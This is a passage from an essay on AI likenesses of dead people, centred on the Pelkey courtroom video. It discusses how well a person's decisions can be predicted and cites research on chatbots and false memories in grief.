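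A simple control would be to ask the same questions without the preceding story. If a model still scored 90%, the story would add very little. New, unpublished novels would be better still, since no model could have learnt how they end.

Even a perfect score on new novels would be weak evidence about how well the decisions of people like Pelkey can be predicted. A novelist usually writes the early chapters knowing roughly what the character will do later, and includes reasons for it. An expert's analysis then selects the decisions those reasons best explain. Pelkey didn't write his emails to prepare readers for what he would say to a man who shot him, and a test made of his actual decisions would include many that surprised his friends.

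### What survivors remember

Even if a court holds a new hearing without the video, the family can't go back to how they remembered Pelkey before they saw it. Wales said she hadn't expected the video to affect her and her family so deeply. For her teenage son, it was a chance to hear his uncle say goodbye.

Helena Ward's 2026 paper addresses the worry that such simulations distort our memories of the dead. For example, a daughter might ask a model of her mother whether her mother was proud of her, and receive a warm, detailed reply in her mother's manner. Months later, she might remember her mother's pride and some of the phrases. If she has forgotten that they came from the model, she will mistake them for memories of her mother.

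Psychologists have shown that false details can enter memory in similar ways. In a 2002 study, Kimberley Wade and colleagues showed 20 adults a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. By the third interview, half of them remembered at least something about the ride, which had never taken place. In 2024, Samantha Chan and colleagues had 200 people watch a video of a robbery. Those who were then questioned by a chatbot that asked misleading questions and confirmed their mistakes formed more than three times as many false memories as those who were not questioned.

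These experiments concerned events, so they do not directly show that a chatbot can change what someone remembers of her mother's opinions or temperament. A daughter with forty years of real memories may also be harder to mislead than somebody who watched a short video once. But the chatbot in the experiment spoke to people only briefly, while a bereaved daughter might talk to her mother's likeness every evening and would have good reason to want its answers to be true.

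Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who had used chatbots while grieving. Some treated the chatbot as a simulation of the person who had died, and others used it as a listener or a friend. Such a conversation may both help someone and mislead her. If a son never resolved a quarrel with his father, an apology from a chatbot might let him sleep, but it might also leave him remembering his father as gentler than he was. We can't estimate from ten interviews how often this happens, and nobody could measure it without a record of what the users remembered beforehand.

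People imagine what the dead would say without computers. Wales heard her brother's voice in her head before anyone made a video, and eulogists have always flattered the dead. But people who imagine a reply usually know that they are imagining it. They also tend to run out of words on subjects the dead person never discussed, whereas a chatbot can talk about those subjects for hours.

Kathleen Coleman, a classicist who spoke at the Harvard event with Wales, worried about a living person's control over a scripted likeness. "Nobody is ever completely predictable," she said. A scripted Pelkey could never say anything that his sister hadn't thought of. A language model could produce something unexpected, but it would come from the training text and from chance, and his sister might still take it for something he would have said.

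The family can at least keep a record of who wrote what. In thirty years, Pelkey's nephew may remember the goodbye much better than how the family made it. If they store the script with the video, under his mother's name and with a note of what she left out and why, he can look it up.
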